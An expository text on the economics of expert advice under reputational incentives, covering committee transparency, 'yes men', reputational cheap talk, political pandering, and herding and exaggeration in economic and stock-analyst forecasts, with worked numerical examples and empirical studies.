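In some versions, members could tell the evaluators how confident they were in their decision. In theory, evaluators should ignore such statements when members are paid for their reputations, because every committee would claim to be confident. But about half of the members made statements that depended on their private signals, and evaluators gave higher ratings to those who expressed more confidence. The ratings contained considerably more information about ability when members could make statements, and were too low on average when they couldn't. So openness can help outsiders judge experts, as Holmström's theory would suggest,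 though a prepared statement is much safer for members than a transcript of everything they said.

An experiment by Fehrler and Hughes comes closer to the Federal Reserve's situation. Renes and Visser report that it compared secret and open deliberation and found that openness led to worse decisions, because members shared information less freely and became unwilling to change their minds. The reduced sharing is consistent with the fall in newcomers' questions and statements at the Federal Reserve. The unwillingness to change their minds is harder to reconcile with the evidence from the Federal Reserve, where newcomers seem to have moved towards their colleagues. The difference may arise because visibly changing one's mind looks like admitting an error, while agreeing with a respected chairman from the start does not.

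Openness doesn't always make committees worse. In another experiment, Mattozzi and Nakaguma found that whether openness or secrecy works better depends on how members' abilities combine with their biases. Fehrler and Janas found that experts gathered more information when the decision-maker consulted them individually, but combined it better when they made the decision as a group. Publishing the Federal Reserve's transcripts likewise brought gains mainly in the views members had prepared alone and losses mainly in the discussion that followed.

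## Advisers who tell listeners what they already believe

A respected chairman learns nothing when a newcomer agrees with him to protect her reputation. Many employees are in a similar position because their boss cannot directly measure the quality of their advice, so he compares it with what he already thinks. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that this comparison gives employees a reason to conform, and that firms create this incentive themselves when they try to make employees work.

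### Paying for agreement

Suppose a boss wants an estimate of next year's sales. His own opinion equals the true figure plus an error with a variance of 1, and nobody has any other information at the start. An employee can make a separate estimate, whose error has a variance of 1 if she does careful research and 3 if she doesn't. The boss can't see how much research she does, so he pays her more the closer her report comes to his opinion. This rewards research, because a more accurate estimate is, on average, closer to his opinion.

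The problem arises when the adviser has some idea of what her listener thinks. Suppose his remarks give her a hint equal to his opinion plus an error with a variance of 2. The difference between her own careful estimate and his opinion also has a variance of 2, 1 from her error and 1 from his. The hint and her estimate are therefore equally good guides to his opinion, so she reports their average. If her estimate is 60 and the hint is 100, she reports 80.

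The boss can work out that she does this. If his opinion is 100, he can double her report, subtract 100 and get back to 60. But he doesn't know exactly what hint she picked up, and any error in that hint stays in his answer, which therefore has an error variance of 1 + 2 = 3. An employee on a fixed salary would have done no research and honestly reported a rough estimate with the same error variance, so in this case the boss has paid for research and gained nothing from it.

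Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. He also expected firms to centralise decisions more because workers wish to conform.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty, so firms don't have to choose between them. In the sales example, the boss could ask for the research estimate and the hint separately, average them himself and pay according to how close that average is to his opinion. The employee would have the same reason to do research and would gain nothing by misstating either number. But she would also lose nothing if the average stayed the same, so the arrangement relies on her having a mild preference for the truth, and on the boss being willing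 to ask what she thinks he wants to hear.

### When the facts come out later

Prendergast's employee conforms because her boss has only his own opinion to judge her by. Models of reputational cheap talk show that an adviser whose listener will eventually learn the truth has more reason to be honest, but may still not be.

Suppose an expert is equally likely to be perfectly informed or useless, and neither she nor her listener knows which. She receives a signal about whether the outcome will be A or B. The signal is always right if she is informed and is a coin toss if she is useless, so overall it is right 75% of the time. She makes a report, and the listener then learns the outcome and revises his belief that she is informed. If he expects her to be honest, a correct report raises that belief from 1/2 to 2/3 and a wrong one cuts it to 0, as for the official whom the public judged only by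 her results.

Everyone initially gives A a probability of 0.8, but the adviser's signal points to B. The chance that B is coming and her signal is right is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The chance that A is coming and her signal is wrong is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. She therefore puts the probability of B at 0.15/0.35, or 0.43. She reports A because that gives her an expected reputation of 0.57 × 2/3 = 0.38, while honestly reporting B gives her 0.43 × 2/3 = 0.29.

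A correct report earns her the same reputation whichever outcome it names, so she simply names the one she thinks more likely. If $q$ is the initial probability of A, a signal of B makes B at least as likely as A only when

$$0.75\,(1-q) \ge 0.25\,q,$$

which means that $q$ is at most 0.75. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, give the same condition for any average level of ability: honesty is possible only if neither outcome starts out more likely than the average expert's signal is to be right. The official's usual policy, which was right 70% of the time, was just inside this limit.

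Beyond the limit, the listener knows that she would say A whatever her signal, so he ignores her report and her information is lost. Her reputation stays at 1/2. She doesn't gain from this, since honest reports would also have left her reputation at 1/2 on average.

Losing the expert's information does no harm if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, because A would still be more likely after an honest report of B and the listener would prepare for A either way. The loss matters when one mistake is much worse. Suppose B is a flood that would do damage of 3, and a precaution costing 1 would prevent it. Without the report, the probability of a flood is 0.2, so the expected damage is 0.6 and the precaution isn't worth its cost. An honest report of B would raise the probability to 0.43 and the expected damage to 1.29, making the precaution worthwhile. So the warnings that the expert suppresses,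 about unlikely but serious dangers, can be the ones her listener most needs.

### Finer signals and vaguer advice

With only two possible signals, the expert can lie only by reversing her report, and for many priors that is too big a lie to be worthwhile. Real advisers can shade their reports a little. A consultant who expects a product to sell 90,000 units when the usual figure is 40,000 can say 75,000.

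Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when signals vary continuously, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium. If it did happen to be one, a slight change in prior beliefs or in the value of reputation would generally destroy it. Suppose the listener expects an expert with signal $s$ to report $m = s$. Her gain from raising the report slightly is

$$\operatorname{cov}\left[\,v(t),\ \frac{\partial \ln p(t \mid m, x)}{\partial m}\ \Big|\ s\,\right],$$

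where $t$ is her ability, $v(t)$ is the value to her of having that ability in the listener's eyes, $x$ is the outcome and $p(t \mid m,x)$ is the listener's belief about her ability once he knows the report and the outcome. The covariance is positive if a slightly higher report would, over the outcomes she considers likely, shift his belief towards higher ability. Dewatripont and colleagues found a similar covariance for the incentive to work. An honest expert needs it to be zero at every signal she might receive.

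Experts report honestly in a few special cases, such as when all outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand or when a signal makes one outcome infinitely more likely than all the rest. Otherwise, in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, they shade their reports towards what the listener already expects, because an extreme report looks like the product of a noisy signal. Forecasters who publish numbers have the same incentive.

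The listener allows for the expert's shading, so he isn't misled on average. But her messages become too coarse to convey fine distinctions. In one equilibrium, she says only whether her signal is above or below what everyone expected.

An expert who privately knows she is able has less reason to conform, because abler experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that if only the adviser knows how accurate her information is, she may even defy an instruction so that others will think her information is accurate. The unpromising fund managers who contradicted their predecessors to look confident behaved similarly.

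### An experiment with coloured balls

Studies of real advisers rarely record what the adviser privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, solved this problem in a laboratory, using images of balls with a coloured core inside a coloured shell. The core stands for the outcome and the shell for the expert's signal. In the informative urn, every shell is the same colour as its core. In the uninformative urn, half the shells are blue and half are orange, whatever the colour of the core.

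One player, the reporter, sees the shell of a ball that is equally likely to come from either urn, and reports a colour. Another, the evaluator, sees the report and then the core, and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The higher this estimate, the more the reporter earns. The odds are the same as in the example of the expert who is either perfectly informed or useless. The game is simpler, though, because reporters can call an orange shell blue but not a blue shell orange.

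In some rounds eight of the ten balls in each urn had blue cores, and in others six did. With eight, a reporter who sees an orange shell should always say blue. With six, the reporter should do what the evaluator expects, so the expectation is self-fulfilling. If the evaluator expects honesty, a reporter who sees an orange shell can expect a rating of 0.44 for saying orange and 0.22 for saying blue. If the evaluator thinks that reporters always say blue, a blue report provides no evidence and leaves the rating at 0.50, which is better than 0.44.

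Meloso and colleagues had 94 people play in pairs for 64 rounds. In other versions, reporters faced a computer that either treated every report as honest or started with no assumption about the reports and learned from experience. Reporters chose a plan before seeing each shell, and the table shows how often they planned to be honest once they had some practice.

| Evaluator | Six blue cores | Eight blue cores |
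|---|---|---|
| Another player | 49% | 37% |
| Trusting computer | 66% | 34% |
| Learning computer | 47% | 37% |

Reporters were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. Facing the trusting computer made them even more honest, but only with six blue cores, where honesty paid more than misreporting if the evaluator trusted the report. Among reporters who faced human evaluators, about 41% mostly planned to misreport in both conditions, and 15% were mostly honest with six blue cores but mostly misreported with eight. The theory allows for both patterns, because either honesty or misreporting can be an equilibrium with six blue cores. It can't explain another 30%, who were mostly honest even with eight blue cores, when honesty cost them money. They may have disliked lying.

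More surprisingly, the evaluators were too harsh on reporters who wrongly said blue. A reporter who says blue when the core is orange may have had a useless signal, but she may also have had a perfect one, seen an orange shell and said blue anyway. The more often reporters misreport, the less a wrong blue report should count against them. With eight blue cores, the evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn at 44% after such a report, given how reporters actually behaved, but their average answer was 30%. With six blue cores, where misreporting was rarer, their average was 35% and the right answer was 40%.

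Evaluators seem to have taken accuracy as a sign of honesty and error as a sign of lying. Their harshness made misreporting less attractive, but it was still worthwhile with eight blue cores. Calling an orange shell blue then raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 22 if the evaluators had judged correctly. With six blue cores, honesty was better by only about 2 points, so reporters had little reason to learn to report honestly.

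### Leaders who follow public opinion

In 1950, Governor Earl Warren of California faced a difficult re-election campaign against an opponent who made an issue of Communist influence. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear they were not Communists, though seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. Polls showed that the public wanted such laws, but Snyder (2011), in an article about the political economist Kenneth Shotts, reports that Warren's later writings show he knew the law went against the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably be ineffective.

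Shotts had used the example in a 2001 paper with Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron. They described a leader as pandering when the leader carries out a policy that voters think is best for them but knows that another would be better. In their model, the leader wants to look competent, and voters may or may not learn how the policy turned out before they vote.

Suppose the same official is an elected leader, and her usual policy, which is 70% likely to be right, is the popular one. Voters re-elect her if they think she is more likely to be able than the average challenger, whose chance is 50%. If they expect her to follow her signal and don't yet know the result, the popular choice puts their estimate of her above 50% and the unpopular one puts it below. She therefore wins with the popular choice unless it has proved wrong, but wins with the unpopular choice only if it has proved right.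 Snyder reports that Scott Ashworth and Shotts found the same unequal burden of proof in a 2010 model.

Now her signal favours the unpopular policy, which makes that policy 56% likely to be right. If voters are sure to learn the result before the election, she wins 56% of the time by following her signal and 44% by pandering, so she follows it. If they have only a 50% chance of learning it, following her signal wins 28% of the time and pandering wins 72%. She will be honest only if voters have at least an 89% chance of learning the result in time.

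Good journalism usually helps because it makes voters more likely to find out, but Ashworth and Shotts found exceptions. Journalists sometimes criticise a good policy by mistake, and fear of such criticism can push a leader towards the popular choice. A press that criticises her only when the evidence is overwhelming can at times leave her freer to do what she thinks is right.

Canes-Wrone and Shotts also examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise's *Presidential responsiveness in election year politics*, presidents responded most to public opinion when re-election was near, and those with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the theory, since a popular choice matters most to a president whose re-election is in doubt. But a president who follows public opinion is pandering only if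 he has reason to think the popular policy is the wrong one, and researchers can't tell that from his budget proposals.

Voters may also be unsure whether a leader shares their goals. In Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), every official knows which policy is best for the public, but some have other goals. Suppose voters deciding for themselves would be right 60% of the time, 80% of officials share the voters' goals, and voters won't learn the result of the first decision before the election. The table shows the average number of right decisions out of two.

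| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.20 |
| An official who can't lose her job | 1.60 |
| A politician who cares most about re-election | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares most about the policy | 1.63 |

A politician who wants above all to stay in office makes the popular choice before the election and does as she likes after it. Voters learn nothing about her from the first decision and would do better with an official who can't lose her job. When politicians care more about policy, elections help slightly, because voters can remove some of the politicians whose goals differ from theirs. If voters are likely enough to learn how the first decision turned out before the election, even officials with different goals will choose the right policy at the start.

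### Admitting ignorance and hiding knowledge

Listeners sometimes ask questions that nobody can answer. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies 2022) describes Backus and Little's 2020 model of this problem. Experts in the model want their listeners to choose well, but only competent experts can tell whether a question has an answer they could find. Competent experts are reluctant to admit ignorance because doing so makes them look incompetent.

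Suppose half of experts are competent and 40% of questions are answerable. Competent experts know the answers to those and recognise the rest as impossible. Incompetent experts know nothing about either kind. Each question has two possible answers, equally likely, and the truth eventually comes out. If everyone were honest, incompetent experts would always say "I don't know" and competent ones would say it 60% of the time, so saying it would lower an expert's reputation from 0.50 to 0.375. A correct answer would raise it to 1, because only competent experts would give answers. An expert who doesn't know the answer therefore has a reason to guess, since a guess has an even chance of being right and gives an expected reputation of 0.50. This applies even to a competent expert who knows that the question is impossible. Listeners can check the answer later, but that doesn't remove the incentive,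 because half of all guesses are right.

The experts in Davies's own model have the opposite fault of hiding knowledge they may have. For example, a doctor advising on a drug that helps half of patients can say "take it" or "take it if you have a certain symptom". If she is competent, the symptom identifies the right choice 90% of the time. If she isn't, it does so 50% of the time. She doesn't know whether she is competent, and both possibilities are equally likely, so her conditional advice would be right 70% of the time and her simple advice 50%.

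Conditional advice also tests her competence. Her reputation rises from 0.50 to 0.64 if the advice is right and falls to 0.17 if it is wrong. Simple advice leaves it at 0.50 either way, because the patient doesn't know which symptoms she could have mentioned. Conditional advice raises the patient's chance of making the right choice by 20 percentage points, but if she will lose her job when her reputation falls below 0.50, it also gives her a 30% chance of dismissal. She will then give simple advice if keeping her job is worth more than two thirds as much to her as getting the patient's choice right.

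Davies attributes the contrast to how each model defines competence. For Backus and Little, competence includes knowing when there is nothing to know, so silence looks bad. In Davies's model, competent experts know something useful but can show it only by risking being wrong.

### Getting honest advice

Clients can check advice against outcomes and reward correct calls, but equal rewards aren't enough to keep experts honest when one outcome is much more likely than the other. The expert who thought B had a probability of 0.43 would have reported B if correctly calling it had been worth at least a third more to her than correctly calling A. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that explicit payments of this general kind can restore honesty if others can verify what the expert said. Meloso and colleagues suggest drawing clients' attention to accuracy, as the website TipRanks does for financial analysts.

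Some advice prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a consultant persuades a firm to cancel a project, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model doesn't cover this case, because they assume that the outcome becomes known whatever the expert says. Prat's remedy for officials, showing the public the result but not the decision, isn't much use here either, since the client who judges the advice usually has to hear it first.

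Checking whether a question was answerable helps discourage guessing. Suppose the listener in the example with impossible questions learns this as well as the truth. A competent expert can then admit that a question is impossible and keep her reputation at 0.50, because every honest expert would have said the same. Answering would reveal that she couldn't tell it was impossible. An incompetent expert expects a reputation of 0.30 if she admits ignorance and 0.20 if she guesses, so she is honest too. But if 70% of questions were answerable, those figures would be 0.15 and 0.35, and she would guess. Someone also has to decide which questions were answerable, and the people best able to do so are usually other experts with reputations of their own.

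Job security removes the doctor's reason for giving simple advice. Davies points out that the client can get the same result by making clear that she will hire the expert only once, because the expert then has no future job to lose. Either way, the client gives up the chance to keep good advisers and replace bad ones.

A boss can also keep his opinion to himself. Without a hint, the employee's best guess of his sales estimate is her own, so she reports it honestly. She also has more reason to do research, which cuts the expected squared gap between her report and his opinion from 4 to 2, compared with 1.33 to 1 when he gives a hint. If her pay falls in proportion to that gap, the boss can get her to do the research with a penalty one sixth as steep.

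Hiding the listener's opinion from the adviser doesn't work when everybody shares that opinion, such as the belief that outcome A has an 80% chance. Advisers who care about a hidden opinion will also try to find it out. Maskin and Tirole predict that politicians who are unsure what voters believe will spend money on polls, but will have less reason than officials with secure jobs to find out which policy is best.

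## Forecasters and analysts: near the consensus or far from it

Economists who predict next year's growth and stock analysts who predict companies' earnings give their advice as a number, so they can adjust it slightly without reversing it, like the consultant who could say 75,000 when expecting 90,000. Most forecasters also compete with dozens of others for attention, which can lead them to move their numbers away from the consensus rather than toward it.

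Some economists have doubted that forecasters shade their forecasts toward the consensus or away from it. Keane and Runkle argued that analysts' livelihoods depend on accuracy, so their published numbers must be what they really expect. Much research that uses forecasts to measure expectations relies on this assumption. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that the assumption can fail even for a forecaster who cares only about seeming accurate.

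### When the honest forecast looks worse

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2% next year. This shared expectation is the consensus, which researchers usually measure as the average of published forecasts. One forecaster's own analysis points to 4%. If her analysis is as precise as the consensus, her best forecast is the average of the two, 3%.

Suppose the consensus growth forecast is 2, an analyst's private signal is 4, and both have a precision of 1, so her honest forecast is 3. The market will think her abler the closer her signal appears to have been to actual growth. If it expects her to be honest, it will infer a signal of 4 from a forecast of 3. But she expects growth of 3, so she expects that signal to miss by a point. If she forecasts 2.5 instead, the market will infer a signal of 3, which is her best guess of growth, and the expected squared miss will fall from 1.5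 to 0.5. She gains because the market credits her private analysis with information she took from the consensus.

If the market expects the forecaster to say 2.5 after a signal of 4, it will infer a signal of 4 when she says 2.5. To make it infer 3, she then has to say 2.25. Once the market expects that, she has to say 2.125, and so on towards the consensus of 2. She always wants the market to infer a signal closer to the consensus than her real one, so the market can't work out her exact signal in any equilibrium.

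She can still reveal whether her signal is above or below 2. In that equilibrium she forecasts either 2.56 or 1.44, the average outcomes in the two cases. A forecaster with a signal of 4 and one with a signal of 2.1 both say 2.56, and neither wants to switch because both think growth will probably exceed 2. These forecasts are no longer shaded, since growth averages 2.56 when she says 2.56, but they are less informative than honest ones. The expected squared error is 1 for someone who knows only the consensus, 0.68 with these two forecasts, and 0.5 with honest forecasts.

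Wanting to be thought a good forecaster leads people to make poor forecasts. Ottaviani and Sørensen note the irony of a 1995 *Economist* report that a group of London dustmen had predicted the economy surprisingly well.

The market could avoid the problem by judging her only on how close her forecast is to the outcome, since she would then forecast 3. But an employer who wants to know how able she is has every reason to also use what her forecast reveals about her signal.

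### When only the winner counts

*The Wall Street Journal* surveys forecasters and typically writes up the most accurate one. Suppose a contest like this has very many entrants and a single prize for whoever comes closest. A forecaster then wins only if she is exactly right, and she shares the prize with everyone else who is exactly right. She therefore wants a forecast that is likely to be right and that, if it is right, few others will have made.

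Suppose her rivals are honest. If growth turns out to be 3, their signals will average 3 and their forecasts 2.5, so more of them will have forecast too low than correctly. The further the outcome is from the consensus, the fewer of them will be right. By saying 3.1 instead of 3, she lowers her own chance of being right by about 1% but lowers the number of rivals who would be right with her by about 10%. She keeps raising her forecast until it reaches 4, which ignores the consensus altogether.

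Her rivals reason the same way, which spreads their forecasts out and makes the outlying positions less lonely. Let $\alpha$ be the weight that each forecaster puts on her own signal, with $1-\alpha$ on the consensus. As before, $\tau$ is the precision of the shared belief and $\eta$ that of the private signal. If the consensus is $m$, the honest forecast is $h$ and she says $f$, she stops moving outward when

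$$(\tau+\eta)(f-h)=\frac{\eta(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2}\,(f-m).$$

The left side is the proportional fall in her chance of being right from a further small step, and the right side is the proportional fall in the number of correct rivals. In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, and the condition simplifies to

$$\tau\alpha^2=\eta(1-\alpha).$$

With equal precisions, $\alpha$ is 0.62 and she says 3.24. The weight is always above the honest one, $\eta/(\tau+\eta)$, which here is 0.5.

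The forecaster still exaggerates when everyone expects it, because the prize depends on the number itself and not on what the market infers from it. The exaggeration also does little harm to readers. A reader who knows the rule can recover her signal exactly, while one who takes her forecast at face value has an expected squared error of 0.53 instead of 0.50.

The average of many contest forecasts is more accurate than the average of many honest ones. If growth is going to be 4, contest forecasts will average 3.24 and honest forecasts will average 3. The honest average is lower because each honest forecast includes the same consensus, so the average counts it too heavily.

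Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, model forecasters who have no private information and all hold the same correct beliefs. Some of their clients follow accuracy closely, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. If only the occasional clients matter, the share of forecasters predicting each outcome matches its probability. For example, if growth has a 70% chance of being 2% and a 30% chance of being 0%, 30% of the forecasters will predict 0%, although they all think 2% is more likely.

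### Both incentives at once

Most forecasters want a good reputation and a high ranking. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, put both into one model. The contest works as above, and the reputational part of the payoff falls with the squared gap that the forecaster expects between the outcome and the signal the market will infer. If $\theta$ is the importance of reputation relative to the contest, the equilibrium weight on private information is

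$$\alpha=\frac{\sqrt{\eta(4\tau+\eta)-\dfrac{8\theta\tau^2}{\tau+\eta}}-\eta}{2\tau}.$$

The two forces cancel, and forecasts are honest, when

$$\theta=\frac{\tau\eta}{2(\tau+\eta)}.$$

With both precisions equal to 1, the forecaster whose signal is 4 behaves as follows.

| Importance of reputation ($\theta$) | Weight on her signal | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
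| 0.50 | 0.37 | 2.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 2.41 |

Shading can now persist in equilibrium because each step towards the consensus lowers the forecaster's payoff from the contest, so she stops before reaching it. As $\theta$ approaches 1, the weight on her signal falls to zero. Above 1, reputation matters too much for this kind of equilibrium to exist, and forecasts become coarse again.

Forecasters in this model are honest only by coincidence, because honesty requires one exact value of $\theta$, and that value rises with the quality of their private information. A forecaster whose incentives made her honest about one subject would exaggerate about a subject she understood better and shade her forecasts toward the consensus on one she understood less well.

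Like other experts, forecasters who privately know they are skilled have another reason to take extreme positions. Marinovic and colleagues find that this motive is strong when public information is good and almost disappears when the outcome is very uncertain.

### What analysts' employers reward

Stock analysts leave a long public record because brokerage houses send their analysts' earnings forecasts to a central database. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts and, when accuracy was the same, for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early and revised their forecasts more often. Young fund managers faced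 a similar risk if they held unusual portfolios, and they too tended to stay close to what their peers did.

The dismissals are better evidence of career concerns than beginners' closeness to the consensus, because beginners may know less, and honest forecasters who know less stay closer to the consensus. In the growth example, an honest forecaster is typically about 0.7 points from the consensus. If her signal were only a third as precise, she would typically be 0.5 points from it.

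Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. The bold forecasts tended to come from analysts with more experience, better past accuracy, larger employers and fewer industries to follow, who probably had better information. The finding therefore doesn't imply that a cautious analyst would become more accurate by being bolder.

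*Balancing Act* finds that herding made analysts with poor access to private information more accurate, but that share prices reacted less to their forecasts. An analyst who copies a good forecast will often be right, but she gives investors no new information.

Ranking gives analysts the opposite incentive. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls money managers to choose the best analysts, and the winners are highly paid. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat this poll and the competition within each firm as tournaments. In data from 1991 to 2007, they found that analysts who were behind partway through a tournament were more likely than those ahead to become bolder. The effect was stronger near the end of the tournament and among inexperienced analysts. A beginner who is generally cautious may therefore still take risks when she is losing, like a fund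 manager far behind the market.

Employers may also want forecasts that are too optimistic. An investment bank that is selling a company's shares wants investors to think well of the company, and optimistic forecasts also bring in buyers who pay commission. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves into and out of the ten most prestigious houses, where analysts usually earn much more.

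In a typical year, about 8% of experienced analysts at these houses moved down, and about 3% of those elsewhere moved up. The table compares analysts in the most extreme tenth on each measure with other analysts.

| Analyst's record | Change in the chance of a move |
|---|---|
| Very inaccurate | 62% more likely to move down |
| Very accurate | 52% more likely to move up |
| Very optimistic, with the same accuracy | 38% less likely to move down |
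| Very optimistic, with the same accuracy | 90% more likely to move up |

Both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had underwritten, accuracy had less effect on their chance of moving down and optimism had more. The same seemed to happen during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Most of the extra risk of moving down for very inaccurate analysts disappeared after 1995, though this estimate is fairly uncertain, and the evidence that optimism came to matter more is weaker still. Hong and Kubik mention a well-known case from the period, in which Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, who valued technology companies with traditional models, and hired Henry Blodget, a former reporter who was happy to follow the companies' own optimistic projections.

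Neither theory fully explains rewards of this kind. An analyst whose forecasts are always above the consensus looks bold, but she may be giving her employer the forecasts it wants rather than trying to win a contest or prove her ability.

Optimism alone doesn't prove such incentives either. Forecasts often start high and come down as the date approaches, which researchers commonly attribute to analysts' wish to please company managers. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* found the same pattern in growth forecasts by Federal Reserve System employees, who had strong reasons to be unbiased.

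### Why agreement does not prove herding

In *Experts’ earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2004) studied forecasts for American, European and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. Analysts' forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual results, which Guedj and Bouchaud took as evidence of strong herding.

Marinovic and colleagues object that honest forecasters can look like this too. Forecasters with poor private information should rely mostly on what everyone knows, so they will make similar forecasts and be wrong together. In the model, the typical gap between an honest forecast and the outcome, divided by the typical gap between that forecast and the average forecast, is

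$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau+\eta}{\eta}}.$$

This equals 5 if private signals have 1/24 of the precision of the shared belief, and 10 if they have 1/99. Guedj and Bouchaud's own results suggest that analysts knew little, since their year-ahead forecasts were about as good as assuming that earnings would not change.

A consensus can also move too little without herding. In the earlier example, honest forecasts averaged 3 when growth was going to be 4, even though the forecasters weren't copying each other.

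A better test is whether the forecast itself could have been used to predict its error. It shouldn't help if the forecast is honest, because an honest forecast already uses everything the forecaster knows. If forecasts above the consensus usually turn out too low, and those below it too high, forecasters are putting too little weight on their private information. If forecasts are usually too far from the consensus, forecasters are putting too much weight on that information. The possibilities for the forecaster with a signal of 4 are as follows.

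| Behaviour | Forecast | Chance that growth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Shading towards the consensus | 2.50 | 76% |
| Honest | 3.00 | 50% |
| Contest | 3.24 | 37% |

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati built a test on these probabilities in 2006, and Marinovic and colleagues report that it found anti-herding among stock analysts. Comparing forecasts on both sides of the consensus helps protect the test from shocks that affect every company, since an unexpectedly good year makes high forecasts seem too close to the consensus and low ones too far from it.

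*Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, by Chen and Jiang, also found that analysts overweighted their private information, especially when it was more favourable than the consensus. The rewards for optimism that Hong and Kubik found would explain that difference, but general overconfidence would not.

These findings are compatible with inexperienced analysts being cautious. Hong and colleagues compared analysts with one another, while Bernhardt and his co-authors compared them with an honest forecaster. Inexperienced analysts could therefore exaggerate less than experienced ones but still more than an honest forecaster would.

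The test can't detect every effect of reputation. In the equilibrium with only two forecasts, growth averages 2.56 when the forecaster says 2.56, so her forecast would pass the test even though she had withheld information.

Two other methods do point to herding. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) found that share prices reacted more strongly to changes in stock recommendations when the new recommendation moved away from the consensus. They concluded that analysts herd, because if analysts do herd, investors would expect one who breaks away to have strong evidence. *Do financial analysts herd?* uses a model in which forecasts become less spread out as the number of forecasters grows if each wants to be near the others, and more spread out if each wants to be different. It finds strong evidence that analysts want their forecasts to be near one another's.

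Both results depend on more assumptions than the test based on errors. Investors may react to a recommendation for reasons other than the analyst's courage, and the number of analysts following a company affects how much everyone knows about it. The first study also uses buy, hold or sell recommendations, which leave less room for exaggeration than a numerical forecast does.

### Random differences between forecasters

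Forecasters may also differ for no good reason. Suppose a quirk in one economist's model raises her forecast to 2.4 this month, while the consensus stays at 2. Next month the quirk is different, and her forecast will probably be closer to 2. A test based on revisions will count this move towards the consensus as herding, while a test based on errors will count the original 2.4 as exaggeration, because such forecasts are too high on average.

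In *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, Clements (2018) showed that the usual tests can wrongly find herding in this way, and also when forecasters are slow to take in new information, because someone who is out of date can learn from the consensus. Clements compared the results of several tests on American forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013 and found little sign of herding.

Whether exchange-rate forecasters appear to herd depends on the test. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, used data up to December 2024 on nine currencies, most of them with around 40 forecasters. Tests based on forecast revisions suggested herding in 86% of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44% when they used the previous one, which forecasters could have seen. Tests based on forecast errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in about half of cases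 and mostly anti-herding in the rest.

Random differences would produce conflicting results like these, and Allayioti and Garratt lean towards a similar explanation, with some overreaction to news. Forecasters also seem to have had little useful information to hide or exaggerate. At horizons of up to six months, more than 90% of them forecast each currency less accurately than someone who assumed the exchange rate would not change.

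### Economic forecasters in public and in private

Marinovic and colleagues estimated their combined model from 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.41 with their own errors, whereas honest forecasts should have had none. Honest forecasters would have put a weight of 0.13 on their private information, but these forecasters put 0.27 on it. So if the consensus was 3% and a forecaster's own analysis said 5%, she published about 3.5% when her best forecast was about 3.3%.

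With these precisions, a pure contest would have produced a weight of 0.32. Reputation may therefore have restrained the exaggeration a little, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a pure contest. The evidence for exaggeration is also less certain than the number of forecasts suggests, because the 1,318 forecasts cover only 33 yearly outcomes, and a surprise such as a recession makes nearly all forecasters wrong at once. Keane and Runkle had criticised earlier tests for overlooking such shared errors.

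In twenty years of growth forecasts, Laster and colleagues found more direct signs that forecasters wanted publicity. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. How far they strayed depended on their industry, as the model predicts if some employers value publicity more than others.

Economic forecasters also seem to become bolder with experience. Marinovic and colleagues report a 2002 study by Owen Lamont, which found that older and more established forecasters made more extreme forecasts and that these were less accurate. Among stock analysts, by contrast, Clement and Tse found that bold forecasts were more accurate. Lamont's result is easier to explain by publicity, or by older forecasters' confidence in their own ability, than by better information.

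An extreme forecast that comes true can make a forecaster's career, but it is weak evidence of good judgement. A researcher interviewed in Marotta on Money's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020) describes a study of inflation and interest-rate forecasts from *The Wall Street Journal*, in which the forecaster who had correctly predicted the most extreme events had by far the worst overall record. Someone who always predicts extremes will correctly predict more of them than a careful colleague, but will be wrong in most ordinary years.

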